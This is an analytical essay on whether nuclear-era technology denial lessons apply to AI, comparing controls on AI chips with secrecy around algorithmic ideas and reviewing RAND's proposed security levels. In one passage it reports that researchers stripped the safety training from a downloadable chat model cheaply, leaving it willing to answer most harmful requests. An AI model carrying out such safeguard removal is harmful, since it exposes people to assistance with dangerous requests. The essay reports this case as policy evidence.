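# Denying rivals AI algorithms: which lessons from weapons programs carry over and which do not

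## What it means to deny a rival hardware or know-how

Technology denial means keeping another country from building something dangerous by withholding what it needs. Since the 1940s, governments have applied it most persistently to nuclear weapons. They can withhold materials and machines, or the knowledge of how to make and use them. Some policymakers now want to treat artificial intelligence the same way, with specialised chips as the materials and algorithmic ideas as the knowledge. The question is which findings from the weapons record carry over to AI, and which depend on features of bombs that AI does not share.

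Hardware denial means keeping a rival from getting the materials or machines it needs, through export controls, agreements among suppliers, or interdiction (stopping shipments in transit). For example, the United States requires a company to get a licence before it ships its most advanced AI chips to China. Know-how denial means keeping a rival from learning how to build the technology, through secrecy, classification, or limits on publication, people and training. For example, the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets US agencies impose secrecy orders on new patent applications that bear on national security. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites the act as a precedent.

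An export control forbids sending an item, software or technical information abroad without a licence, so it can be used to deny a rival either hardware or know-how. Under the American "deemed export" rule, a firm needs a licence even to share a controlled technology with a foreign person, because the law treats the sharing itself as an export.

Denial seldom lasts forever. In *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, Sytsma (2026) observes that an AI capability gets cheaper to copy once someone has demonstrated it, because chips and algorithms keep improving and knowledge of how it works spreads. It therefore makes sense to judge a denial policy by the lag, the time between a leader reaching a capability and a follower matching it. A policy that doesn't stop a rival can still be worthwhile if it lengthens the lag enough for the leader to do something useful with the time.

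### What a bomb program needs

A nuclear weapon requires fissile material, a design, and skilled people. The fissile material is highly enriched uranium or plutonium. The design specifies how to bring this material together fast enough to explode. The people include physicists, as well as the chemists, metallurgists and engineers who turn a drawing into a working plant.

Producing the fissile material is the most difficult step in building a nuclear weapon, according to *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008). One route is to make plutonium-239 in a nuclear reactor and then separate it chemically from the intensely radioactive fuel. The other is to enrich uranium, which means raising the share of the isotope uranium-235 from less than one percent in the natural metal. Because uranium's isotopes are chemically identical, an enrichment plant has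 to separate them using a very small difference in weight.

Such a plant is large because each step enriches the uranium only slightly. In gaseous diffusion, one of the methods the United States used in the Second World War, pumps force a uranium gas through porous barriers, and the lighter molecules pass slightly more readily. The separation factor is the ratio of uranium-235 to other uranium in the enriched stream, divided by the same ratio in the waste stream. Wood and his co-authors put this factor at no more than 1.004 for gaseous diffusion. Natural uranium has about one atom of uranium-235 for every 139 others, and weapons-grade uranium has about nine for every one, so the ratio must rise some 1,250-fold. At 1.004 a step, that takes at least roughly 1,800 steps in series, each with its own compressors and barriers.

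The American wartime bomb program spent most of its money on its hardest task, producing fissile material. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013), estimates that about 80 percent of the spending went to plants for this purpose. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* reproduces the underlying figures, which come from the official history of the US Atomic Energy Commission. Of $1,890 million spent through the end of 1945, the uranium complex at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, took $1,188 million and the plutonium works at Hanford, Washington, took $390 million, together 84 percent. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, took $74 million, or 4 percent. The Oak Ridge total also covers a headquarters, utilities and a research laboratory. Without those, the three uranium plants and Hanford still come to 74 percent.

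Cost is an imperfect measure of difficulty, and in one respect these figures overstate what a second country would face. The National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?* describes how the United States pursued three uranium enrichment methods in parallel at Oak Ridge. A later program that knows which methods work can avoid some of that parallel work, but it still has to build an enrichment plant.

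A second complication, which matters more for the comparison with AI, is that denying hardware and denying know-how overlap. Physicists all over the world already knew about chain reactions, critical mass and the basic ideas of enrichment before Hiroshima, so the US government could publish the physics in 1945 without helping rivals much. Wellerstein points out that it left out the chemistry, the metallurgy, the engineering know-how and the construction of the production plants. Building those plants took a great deal of know-how, so a government that guarded plant engineering was denying rivals both know-how and hardware. It is often hard to say afterwards which of the two held a rival back.

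### What an AI program needs

Modern AI depends on compute, data and algorithms. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) for the American research organisation RAND, uses this division. Compute is the processing work done by AI chips, counted in arithmetic operations. Data is the text, images and other material a model learns from. Algorithms are the methods that turn compute and data into a working system. An algorithmic insight is a technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves such systems.

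These insights apply at different stages of a model's development and use. The transformer, the network design behind most current language models, is an insight about what kind of network to train. Reinforcement learning from human feedback improves an existing model by training it on people's judgements of its answers. Quantization makes a finished model cheaper to run by storing its numbers at lower precision. The RAND definition covers both the idea and its implementation, but excludes general knowledge that is already public.

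Combining the inputs produces a file of learned numbers, the model weights. Anyone who has the weights, and chips to run them on, can use the model. Weights have no good counterpart in a bomb program. The closest is the finished bomb, which nobody can copy like a file. Weights also differ from ordinary know-how, because a thief can use them without understanding how they were made. An algorithmic insight is more like a recipe, since whoever has it must still train a model.

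Developers use compute for training, experiments and inference. In training, chips pass data through the model and adjust its weights after each batch to improve its predictions. In experiments, a laboratory does trial runs to find out which ideas work before it commits to a large final run. In inference, chips run the finished model to answer users' requests.

Experiments take up more of AI developers' compute spending than most people expect. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. Only about $500 million of that went to the final runs behind released models, and the rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research. Epoch AI, the research group they wrote for, also cites press reports that OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on inference that year.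 At two much smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, final runs took about 12 and 23 percent of research and development compute spending. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs may account for a larger share of the actual operations than of the spending.

The economic case for guarding ideas is that if most of the cost lies in finding out what works, a competitor who learns the answer from the leader could reproduce the result for a fraction of the price. Denain and Wu are cautious about this argument. A follower who skips the experiments should spend a larger share on final training runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai does not clearly fit it, and a sample of three companies is too small to settle the matter.

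Muon is a simple example of an algorithmic improvement. During training, an optimizer decides how far to move each weight after each batch of data, and for years the standard optimizer was AdamW. Muon treats the proposed changes to a whole grid of weights together and evens them out, so that a few strong directions do not dominate the rest. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, added two adjustments that made it work on large models, and reported that it matched AdamW's results with about half the compute. Liu and several co-authors worked at Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, and they published the method openly. The developers of GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek-V4, two other Chinese model families, later adopted it, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

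The factor of two is the developers' own figure, and it depends on what is measured. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compares the two optimizers on small models. Muon did better in every main comparison on equal data, but AdamW did better on language models when the comparison was by running time, because the reference version of Muon spent over half of the training time on its own calculations. An insight that is easy to describe can still need careful engineering before it is useful.

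To compare chips and ideas on one scale, researchers speak of effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms:

effective compute = compute × algorithmic efficiency

A laboratory with 10,000 chips and a method that doubles efficiency has the same effective compute as one with 20,000 of the same chips and the old method. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, for language models evaluated from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, roughly a threefold gain each year. Training compute at the frontier (the most capable systems and the laboratories that build them) grew about fivefold a year, so effective compute grew about fifteenfold. Multiplying the two factors treats them as separate, which is convenient but not quite right.

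Hardware and know-how are linked because laboratories discover algorithms by running experiments, and experiments need chips. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tried to measure this link. He catalogued 36 innovations behind two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and used the original papers to estimate how much hardware each had taken to develop. About half would have been possible on no more than eight H100s, a powerful Nvidia chip that large developers use by the thousand. The original transformer paper describes models trained on a single machine with eight older chips. But Barnett counted only published experiments, and failed attempts and later tests at scale can use far more hardware. Chip controls may therefore slow a rival's algorithmic research as well as its training runs, though his figures suggest that only very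 tight limits would slow the research much.

### Findings from weapons, and how AI might differ

Comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons usually begin with the scarce physical input. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) doubt most of the nuclear analogy but accept that an advanced model requires advanced chips, just as a bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case and found that several proposals treat chips as the equivalent of fissile material. Algorithmic insights then correspond to bomb designs and plant engineering.

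People who reason this way usually draw four findings from the weapons record. Later sections test these findings, along with three proposed differences between weapons and AI, so this section does not treat either list as established.

1. Physical bottlenecks delay a program more than secrecy does. Wellerstein gives the example of wartime Germany, whose physicists were not too far behind in their understanding but whose program never came close to industrial production.
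2. Secrecy buys a few years at most. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose work Hatz summarises, points to Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project and expects key AI ideas to leak even under security as tight as that at Los Alamos.
3. Tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire by practice and cannot fully write down, slows those who hold only documents. Iraq's secret enrichment program of 1987 floundered until several German engineers helped, as Wood and colleagues recount.
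4. Hardware controls weaken as the controlled technology stands still and rivals' industries improve. The usual example is the gas centrifuge, a machine for enriching uranium that spread from the Netherlands to Pakistan and beyond.

The four lessons do not support a single policy. Taken alone, the first two favour controlling hardware. The third is somewhat reassuring for those who want to guard ideas, since a stolen document may be less useful than it looks. The fourth is a reason not to expect a chip control to keep working for decades. All four also rest on a small number of programs, in which secrecy, hardware controls, money and politics operated at the same time.

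The first proposed difference is that AI ideas are more open and spread faster. Companies publish methods and release models for anyone to download. Denain and Wu write that developers can also pick up ideas from rumours, by training on a stronger model's outputs (distillation), by working backwards from a model's behaviour, or just from learning that something is possible.

The Manhattan Project was a military program, whereas private firms lead AI. Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable machine-learning models built by firms in 2023 and two built by governments. Commercial laboratories may leak more secrets than a military program would, because their staff change employers and the public uses their products. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a 2023 breach at OpenAI that exposed internal details of its AI development, and argues that breakthroughs don't stay inside one institution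 or country because talent moves.

The remaining difference is that AI developers keep needing compute. A state that has made enough fissile material for a bomb has it for a very long time, while an AI developer needs chips for each new round of experiments and training, and for every answer its models give. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, roughly three times what it budgeted the year before, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. But OpenAI has a very large number of customers, and a government that wanted one dangerous capability for its own use might need far less.

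## The case for controlling chips

Supporters of chip controls think the main lesson of past weapons programs is that a government that wants to hold others back should concentrate on hardware, which is scarce and hard to make. Ideas, they argue, leak even from well-guarded programs. They think this lesson applies to AI almost unchanged. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that governments should treat advanced AI chips the way they treat enriched uranium.

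### Compute as fissile material

Governments restricted exports of fissile material, chemical weapon precursors and dangerous pathogens, and Hendrycks and colleagues think this helped keep catastrophes rare. They argue that chips are the equivalent input for AI. Like enriched uranium, chips take an intricate and expensive industrial process to make. The amount of compute also largely determines what an AI system can do, much as the amount of fissile material influences a bomb's yield.

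The argument depends mostly on the claim that more compute makes AI more capable. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that leading AI companies spend far more on compute than on researchers or data. They also cite analyses in which compute and benchmark scores correlate at over 95 percent. Finally, they appeal to scaling laws, which describe how performance improves regularly as developers train models with more compute. These laws have held over fifteen orders of magnitude.

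This is good evidence that compute matters a great deal, but weaker evidence that it decides who is ahead. We can't infer much about two laboratories whose budgets differ by a factor of three from a correlation across models whose compute differs by factors of millions. Newer models also tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so some of the correlation is due to the algorithms. The comparison with bomb yield has a similar weakness, because yield also depends on how well the bomb's design uses the material.

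If compute does limit capability, a government that knows where the chips are can limit what others build. Hendrycks and colleagues would require sellers to apply for a licence that names the chips, the buyer and any planned transfers. Inspectors would then check that the chips are at their declared locations. If a firm in Singapore bought chips legally and sent them on to China, inspectors would find them missing. Tamper-evident cameras could monitor the chips between visits, and officials would confirm that obsolete chips had been destroyed, not secretly resold.

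Chips also allow a kind of control that uranium does not, because manufacturers can program them. A chip could estimate its position from the time signals take to travel between it and several known landmarks. The estimate is accurate only to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, but that is usually enough to tell which country the chip is in. The chip could shut itself down if someone had moved it across a forbidden border. Hendrycks and colleagues present such features as a supplement to export controls, since a determined smuggler might defeat these features.

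These controls are aimed mainly at terrorist groups and small pariah states. To restrain a superpower, Hendrycks and colleagues rely on the threat of sabotage, because a state that raced for dominance through AI would expect its rivals to disable the project. They hope that China would guard its own chips out of self-interest, much as Russia and the United States cooperated to secure Soviet weapons material after 1991. But their example of smuggling is a shipment to China, so the paper does not fully separate keeping chips from terrorists and pariah states from restraining a superpower.

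Hendrycks and colleagues are much less hopeful about guarding ideas than about controlling chips. Stopping the best spy agencies could take years of extreme effort. They write that Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of the researchers at most American AI companies. Removing them would send their skills abroad, and the remaining staff would have to move somewhere isolated. They therefore recommend security strong enough to stop terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders, which is a much lower standard.

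### Why chips are easier to control than ideas

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in more detail that a government should start with compute. They contend that compute is highly detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and that only a few firms supply it. They rate algorithms low on detectability and excludability.

Large AI projects are detectable because they use so much electricity. A standard unit of eight H100 chips draws about 10 kilowatts, so a cluster of 20,000 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres worldwide had a capacity above roughly 100 megawatts in 2023. A government could find most of them in satellite images, although a state might hide one underground or inside another industrial site.

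Uranium is radioactive, so inspectors can detect it and compare its emissions with its known properties, and border officials can scan cargo for it. Chips emit no radiation, and a crate of them looks like a crate of other electronics. Sastry and colleagues concede this difference. Because of it, a government can more easily notice a large data centre than the shipments that fill it.

Even after finding a data centre, an inspector may not know what it is being used for. Power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that software can recognise AI training with 95 percent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. But this result comes from cloud services whose users were not trying to hide, and nobody has systematically tested the software against users who disguise their work.

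Excludability means that an owner can stop others from using something. A chip can do only so much work at a time, and whoever has it can disconnect everyone else. Similarly, two countries cannot both put the same kilogram of enriched uranium in a bomb. But anyone who downloads a published paper can copy the algorithm in it at almost no cost. Sastry and colleagues give the example of the American government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict RSA, an encryption method. However, developers can rent chips over the internet, unlike uranium, so a government that wants to exclude a rival has to watch cloud companies as well as shipments.

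Both inputs are also easy to measure. Inspectors weigh uranium and test how far someone has enriched it. From a country's enrichment capacity they can work out its breakout time, the shortest time in which it could make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. A similar calculation works for chips. An H100 can perform at most about 990 trillion operations a second, and Sastry and colleagues assume that training uses about 30 percent of this. They put the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. So 20,000 H100s would need:

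2 × 10²⁵ ÷ (20,000 × 990 × 10¹² × 0.3) ≈ 3.4 million seconds, or about 39 days

This calculation only works for a known method, because an inspector who counts a rival's chips cannot see how efficient its algorithms are.

The supply of chips is more concentrated than the supply of nuclear equipment. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, the Taiwanese company TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. Only the Dutch company ASML made the machines TSMC relied on to print very fine patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips, the main type used for AI. By contrast, between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states. This concentration is the best reason to think that chip controls could work better than nuclear controls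 did, but it may not last.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Sastry and colleagues note that a chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium. The chip does the processing, and a data centre is like an enrichment plant. Centrifuges spread despite the controls on them, so the nuclear record is less reassuring than the slogan about enriched uranium suggests.

Anyone with access to a model's weights can copy them, which is impossible with enriched uranium. Sastry and colleagues concede that the release of weights has no obvious parallel in nuclear proliferation. Someone who downloads the weights can skip the training. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues thought that running a single copy of a model might take only a few dozen chips, compared with the many thousands needed to train it.

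Safeguards built into a model do not solve this problem, because anyone who has the weights can modify the model. Sastry and colleagues describe how researchers spent $200 and used one graphics chip to remove the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had released for anyone to download. The modified model then answered the vast majority of harmful requests.

Advocates of chip controls therefore need at least some control over information. Hendrycks and colleagues think that publicly releasing a model that could help build weapons of mass destruction could be worse than a superpower stealing it, because nobody can reverse the release and terrorists can use the model too. They propose an international ban on releasing the weights of models with the skills of an expert virologist. But a company can lock away weights, which are a single file, more easily than ideas that researchers carry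 in their heads. One can therefore believe that a company can protect its weights from most thieves and still doubt that it can keep its methods secret for long.

### A Non-Proliferation Treaty for chips

Export controls depend on what each government decides, so some advocates want a treaty. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Article III of the NPT restricts exports of nuclear material and processing equipment to countries that do not accept safeguards, including inspections, from the International Atomic Energy Agency. Under Belfield's agreement, members would export large quantities of the best AI chips only to countries that met the standards of a new International AI Agency. A country that fell short could regain access by complying.

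Belfield would build this up in four phases:

1. Members give each advanced chip a unique identity and record its transfers. Reports from just six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to start the register.
2. Suppliers keep a record of who is responsible for each chip, and auditors check a random sample.
3. Manufacturers build in features such as location checks, or a processor that slows the chip down unless it keeps receiving approval.
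4. Members withhold chips from countries that stay outside the system.

Belfield thinks the threat to withhold AI chips would remain effective because the chips are hard to stockpile. New generations arrive so quickly that a company has to keep buying to stay at the frontier. Controls would burden ordinary trade little, since fewer than one in 400,000 chips is an AI chip of this kind.

The plan depends on the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea staying aligned. Belfield expects this because they worry about China, value their alliances with Washington, and would not want an unregulated "compute haven" to undercut their own rules. The first two reasons already sustain today's export controls. The third is more speculative, because it depends on these governments adopting strict AI rules at home and caring about protecting them. Belfield also assumes that American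 support for chip controls will last.

China is the hardest problem for the analogy with the NPT. Belfield considers an agency made up of American allies more likely than one that includes China, though China could in principle gain access to chips by accepting the agency's standards. In work that Hatz reviews, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the NPT became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. They contrast it with the Baruch Plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union rejected as an attempt to preserve American dominance. A chip agreement without China would be more like a suppliers' cartel than the NPT. It might still slow China down, but it could not rely on the shared interest that helped the NPT succeed.

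*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would draw a similar line between members and outsiders. Under its draft text, sales of AI chips among members would be tracked and approved by default, while sales to anyone else would be refused by default. The refusal also covers equipment for making AI chips, which matters because an outsider with that equipment could eventually make its own.

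Timing is another difficulty. Ansari classifies 20 hardware mechanisms by how ready they are and finds that those a treaty would need most, such as a tamper-resistant meter on the chip that counts its operations, are the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, which would then take about four more years to spread widely enough. Other countries may learn to make advanced chips themselves in those roughly five and a half to eight years.

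### What would sink this view

The argument would fail if rivals had cheap substitutes for the controlled chips. A rival might make its own advanced chips, or get by with a larger number of inferior ones. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that chip controls encourage both, because a country that cannot buy chips has more reason to build an industry independent of the United States. Belfield judged in 2024 that self-sufficiency was years if not decades away for countries cut off from the chips. If a rival can already get enough compute at a price it will pay, the controls only raise its costs.

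Better ideas could also make chips matter much less. Belfield acknowledges that the case for his proposals would be much weaker if scaling stopped working, if algorithms improved significantly, or if developers learned to spread training across many sites. Sastry and colleagues reply that better algorithms help the leaders too. As long as more compute keeps improving performance, the most capable models will still need the most chips, even as older capabilities come to require less compute.

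This reply works better for competition between states than for keeping dangerous tools from terrorists. A state that wants to stay ahead cares about the gap between its models and its rival's. A terrorist group needs only a model good enough for an attack, even if others have better ones. If the roughly threefold yearly efficiency gain that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite continued, a training run that takes 20,000 chips today would take about 250 in four years.

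Some dangerous models may never need many chips. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, outperformed people at its task with less than a hundredth of GPT-4's training compute. Sastry and colleagues accept that chip controls cannot reliably reach specialised systems like this, and that for general models the controls mostly delay others from getting a capability. They want governments to use the delay to prepare defences.

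## The case for guarding algorithmic ideas

Better algorithms let a rival do more with the chips it already has, which even advocates of chip controls accept as a weakness in their case. Some writers conclude that governments and AI companies should guard algorithms as well as chips, or even guard algorithms first. In their view, ideas leak mainly because AI companies hardly try to protect them. Serious security might keep the most valuable ideas from rivals for long enough to matter, though it would not keep them secret forever.

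### Aschenbrenner's argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known early case for this view in June 2024. In "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*, he argued that AI companies must protect both their model weights and their algorithmic secrets from foreign spies. He expected weights to become critical once developers reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. He considered the secrets more urgent because researchers were already working out the methods AGI would depend on.

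He expressed the value of these secrets in compute. Algorithmic efficiency was improving by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold. At that rate:

a two-year lead in methods = 10^(0.5 × 2) = 10 times the compute

a four-year lead in methods = 10^(0.5 × 4) = 100 times the compute

Aschenbrenner expected American laboratories to be years ahead if they kept their secrets, a lead he estimated would be worth 10 to 100 times as much compute. By comparison, he guessed that American export controls raised the cost of compute for Chinese laboratories about threefold. If both guesses are right, one year's worth of leaked methods would offset the controls.

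He also thought some secrets might matter more than any number of chips. Laboratories were running short of text to train on, so he expected that simply building larger models would stop working, and that only laboratories that found the next approach could keep making progress.

Aschenbrenner thought that companies could protect these secrets. Many employees may know the basic idea behind a breakthrough, but he estimated that only dozens need to know how to make it work, which is few enough for a company to vet and monitor. He pointed to trading firms, which keep their advantage even though their staff could give all of it away in an hour's conversation. The example is encouraging, but trading firms mostly protect themselves from competitors, not from a large country's intelligence service, and they don't sell the public access to what they are hiding. Aschenbrenner himself believed that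 only a government could protect AI secrets from a determined state.

He expected companies to object that strict security would slow their research. He replied that a 10 percent slowdown might hurt one company against its competitors, but the country would be better off keeping 90 percent of its progress as a lead than making full progress and having it all stolen. This reply leaves out what the rival discovers for itself. Suppose two countries start level, and over two years the leader's methods improve tenfold without strict security and about eightfold with it. If the rival steals nothing but improves its own methods threefold, the leader ends up ahead by a factor of about 2.6, not eight. That lead may still be worth having, but if the rival can manage an eightfold improvement alone, strict security slows the leader without giving it a lead.

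Aschenbrenner takes his precedent from early work on nuclear reactors. In 1940 Enrico Fermi's measurements suggested that graphite would work as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. The physicist Leo Szilard persuaded him, with difficulty, not to publish. A few months later Walther Bothe in Germany measured graphite incorrectly and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. The German scientists had no American figures to check this against, so they turned to heavy water, a mistake that Aschenbrenner thinks doomed their program.

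This is a good example of a very small secret delaying a rival for a long time, but the secrecy only worked because Bothe had made an error. Wellerstein points out that Germany never came close to the industrial production that a bomb required, so a correct measurement would probably not have been enough to build one.

### How the forecast turned out

Aschenbrenner predicted that American laboratories would leak the key breakthroughs for AGI to China within 12 to 24 months, and that nobody could reverse the damage. That period ended in June 2026. It is hard to say whether he was right, because a skilful theft may go unnoticed and intelligence agencies rarely publish what they know.

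*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that thieves have taken AI research from at least two frontier companies, and that there are probably many similar cases the public does not know about. Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*, July 2026). According to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*, one former researcher at both companies is 90 percent sure that they employ Chinese spies, though this is an opinion and not a documented case.

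None of this shows that theft gave China the key breakthroughs. In Senate testimony in April, Toner (2026) agreed that American companies are exposed to hackers and disloyal insiders. But she also said that Chinese scientists are innovative, and warned against basing policy on the assumption that their progress comes solely from theft.

Reinforcement learning is a useful test because Aschenbrenner named it as one of the likely sources of the next breakthrough. In January 2025, seven months after his essay appeared, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a paper on using reinforcement learning to train a model called R1 to reason. The kind of know-how he wanted to withhold from China was therefore public well within his window. DeepSeek may have had some help. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that, according to American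 security agencies, Chinese AI companies systematically train on the outputs of American models. But tighter security at San Francisco labs does not stop a rival from working out an idea for itself. Aschenbrenner was right that China would soon have much of this know-how, but he underestimated how much China could get without stealing it.

He also expected the gap between secret and open models to widen, since the leading laboratories had stopped publishing their methods. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard*, a 2026 forum post written partly with AI, rates this as his clearest miss, but concedes that he was right on a narrower reading, because the best models are still proprietary. The broader reading matters more for policy, because if open models stay close behind, the secrets are worth much less than a hundredfold advantage in compute.

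### Which ideas are hard to protect

Aschenbrenner wrote more about why companies should protect their secrets than about how. Two years later, *AI Integrity* (2026) still described the security of algorithmic secrets as a significantly underdeveloped field. The RAND study *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, published in July 2026, is the most detailed attempt so far to develop it. In it, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues ask what security a company would need to protect a given insight from a given kind of attacker.

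They do not say which ideas should be secret. They write that this depends on whether an idea could enable serious harm, how soon others would find it independently, what competitors are doing, and how fast AI ought to advance. They also do not estimate the damage from a theft. Someone could accept their whole analysis and still think that companies should publish most of what they discover.

They divide algorithmic insights into three kinds, according to when developers use them:

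- Training insights, such as the discovery of how best to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more data.
- Post-training insights, such as cheap ways to teach an existing model to follow instructions better.
- Inference insights, such as scaffolding, the software around a finished model that lets it use tools or work through a long task.

Training insights have historically produced large and durable gains, but many people on a research team often need to know about them, so Aschenbrenner's estimate of a few dozen people looks optimistic for some of the most important ideas. Post-training and inference insights can require so little compute that a small group could apply them to a model it has downloaded, so keeping large numbers of chips from that group would not help much.

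Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe four properties that affect how hard an insight is to protect:

| Property | Easier to protect | Harder to protect |
|---|---|---|
| Size | A training system with tens of thousands of lines of code | A trick that takes a few sentences to explain |
| Access | A small research team uses it | Engineers across the company need it for their work |
| Location | There are few copies, all in places the company controls | It is in code, documents, slides and people's memories |
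| Observability | It leaves no visible trace in the finished model | Outsiders can notice it by using the model |

An insight can have one property that favors guarding it and lack another. A laboratory might keep secret how it trains a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, but its customers will see that such models are possible and roughly how they behave.

Two further properties determine how much an insight is worth to a thief. Transferability is how easily it carries over to other models, tasks and hardware. Shelf life is how long it remains an advantage until something better replaces it or others discover it. Some insights stay valuable for years and others for only weeks. A company has little reason to spend two years building a secure facility to protect an idea that competitors will have within months.

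Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong link between how valuable an idea is and how easy it is to defend. Workshop participants told them that an idea as important as the transformer could leak in a casual conversation at a party. Muon, an optimizer that its developers say halves the compute needed for training, is also compact enough to outline in a few sentences.

In a bomb program, the plant that makes fissile material is both the most valuable part and the hardest to copy. An AI company, by contrast, cannot assume that its best ideas are hard to copy because they are complex, so it also has to guard a great deal of ordinary communication.

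### Five levels of security

RAND proposes compartmentalization, dividing knowledge among separate groups so that few people know all of it. The study sets out five cumulative levels of security, each designed to stop stronger attackers than the last. At each level, RAND assumes that the company already protects its model weights to a similar standard.

| Level | Attacker | Main additions to working life |
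|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with some expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Ordinary security hygiene |
| 2 | One professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Teams share sensitive research only with those who need it |
| 3 | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or a disloyal employee | Formal compartments, monitoring of staff, no personal devices for research |
| 4 | 100 specialists backed by a state, one year, up to $10 million | Two-person access, separate encryption for each compartment, travel rules |
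| 5 | 1,000 specialists backed by a state, years of work, up to $1 billion | Isolated sites, security clearances, no remote work |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the levels with an invented researcher, Dr. Chen, who chooses training data and wants to know how a secret training recipe depends on the data it uses. With no compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At level 2, her manager asks the other team's leader, who sends her a summary. At level 3, an authorised researcher writes a version that leaves out the techniques, and software logs the transfer. At level 4, two people must approve the request, and her copy carries a hidden mark that would identify it if it leaked.

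By level 5, Dr. Chen does not even know who works on the recipe. Her request goes through administrators cleared to handle it but not to see the technical content. Two researchers write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and staff carry it to a handover point on removable media. She still gets an answer, but she can't ask a quick follow-up or notice something in the recipe that nobody thought to mention.

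Levels 4 and 5 would restrict employees' private lives as well. At level 4, staff would follow strict rules on foreign travel and report certain relationships to the company. The company would also review their publications and set rules for their social media use. They could work remotely only from approved fixed locations. At level 5, all work on the protected ideas would take place at secure sites, possibly with living quarters. Anyone in one of the most sensitive compartments could not belong to any other. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that this last rule is particularly awkward for AI research, where progress often depends on combining ideas from several areas.

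Companies need years to arrange secure buildings, vetted staff and separate supply chains, and they may need government help with some of them. Even then, a level 5 system is described cautiously, as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

The levels draw on a RAND workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, questionnaires and follow-up interviews. Twenty experts took part, ten of them in person. They rated how feasible various attacks were for each class of attacker and how well defences would work, and the RAND team looked for gaps between the two. The experts agreed most on compartmentalization, the basic measures of levels 1 and 2, and the importance of personnel. They consistently ranked human sources, including employees who reveal something by accident, as a greater threat than technical attacks.

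Participants disagreed about physical security. Those from the intelligence world mostly thought shielded and soundproofed facilities were essential against a hostile state, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted they were worth the money. The measures likely to slow research were also very controversial, although both sides largely accepted that strong security would be expensive and that weaker security would fail.

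Most participants were security specialists, and only one was listed as an expert in AI research. The workshop is therefore better evidence about what would stop a spy than about how much research a company would lose by trying to stop one. RAND gives no estimate of that loss, and Aschenbrenner's 10 percent was only an illustration. This is a serious gap because the case for guarding ideas depends on the leader continuing to make discoveries faster than its rivals.

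### Stolen weights and stolen ideas

A company can keep its weights on a small number of guarded servers. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that developers could already use proven technology to build data centres that protect models from advanced state attackers. Ideas cannot be confined to a building, because the researchers who know them leave work each day. But protecting weights also helps protect ideas, since someone who obtains the weights can sometimes work out part of how the developer made them.

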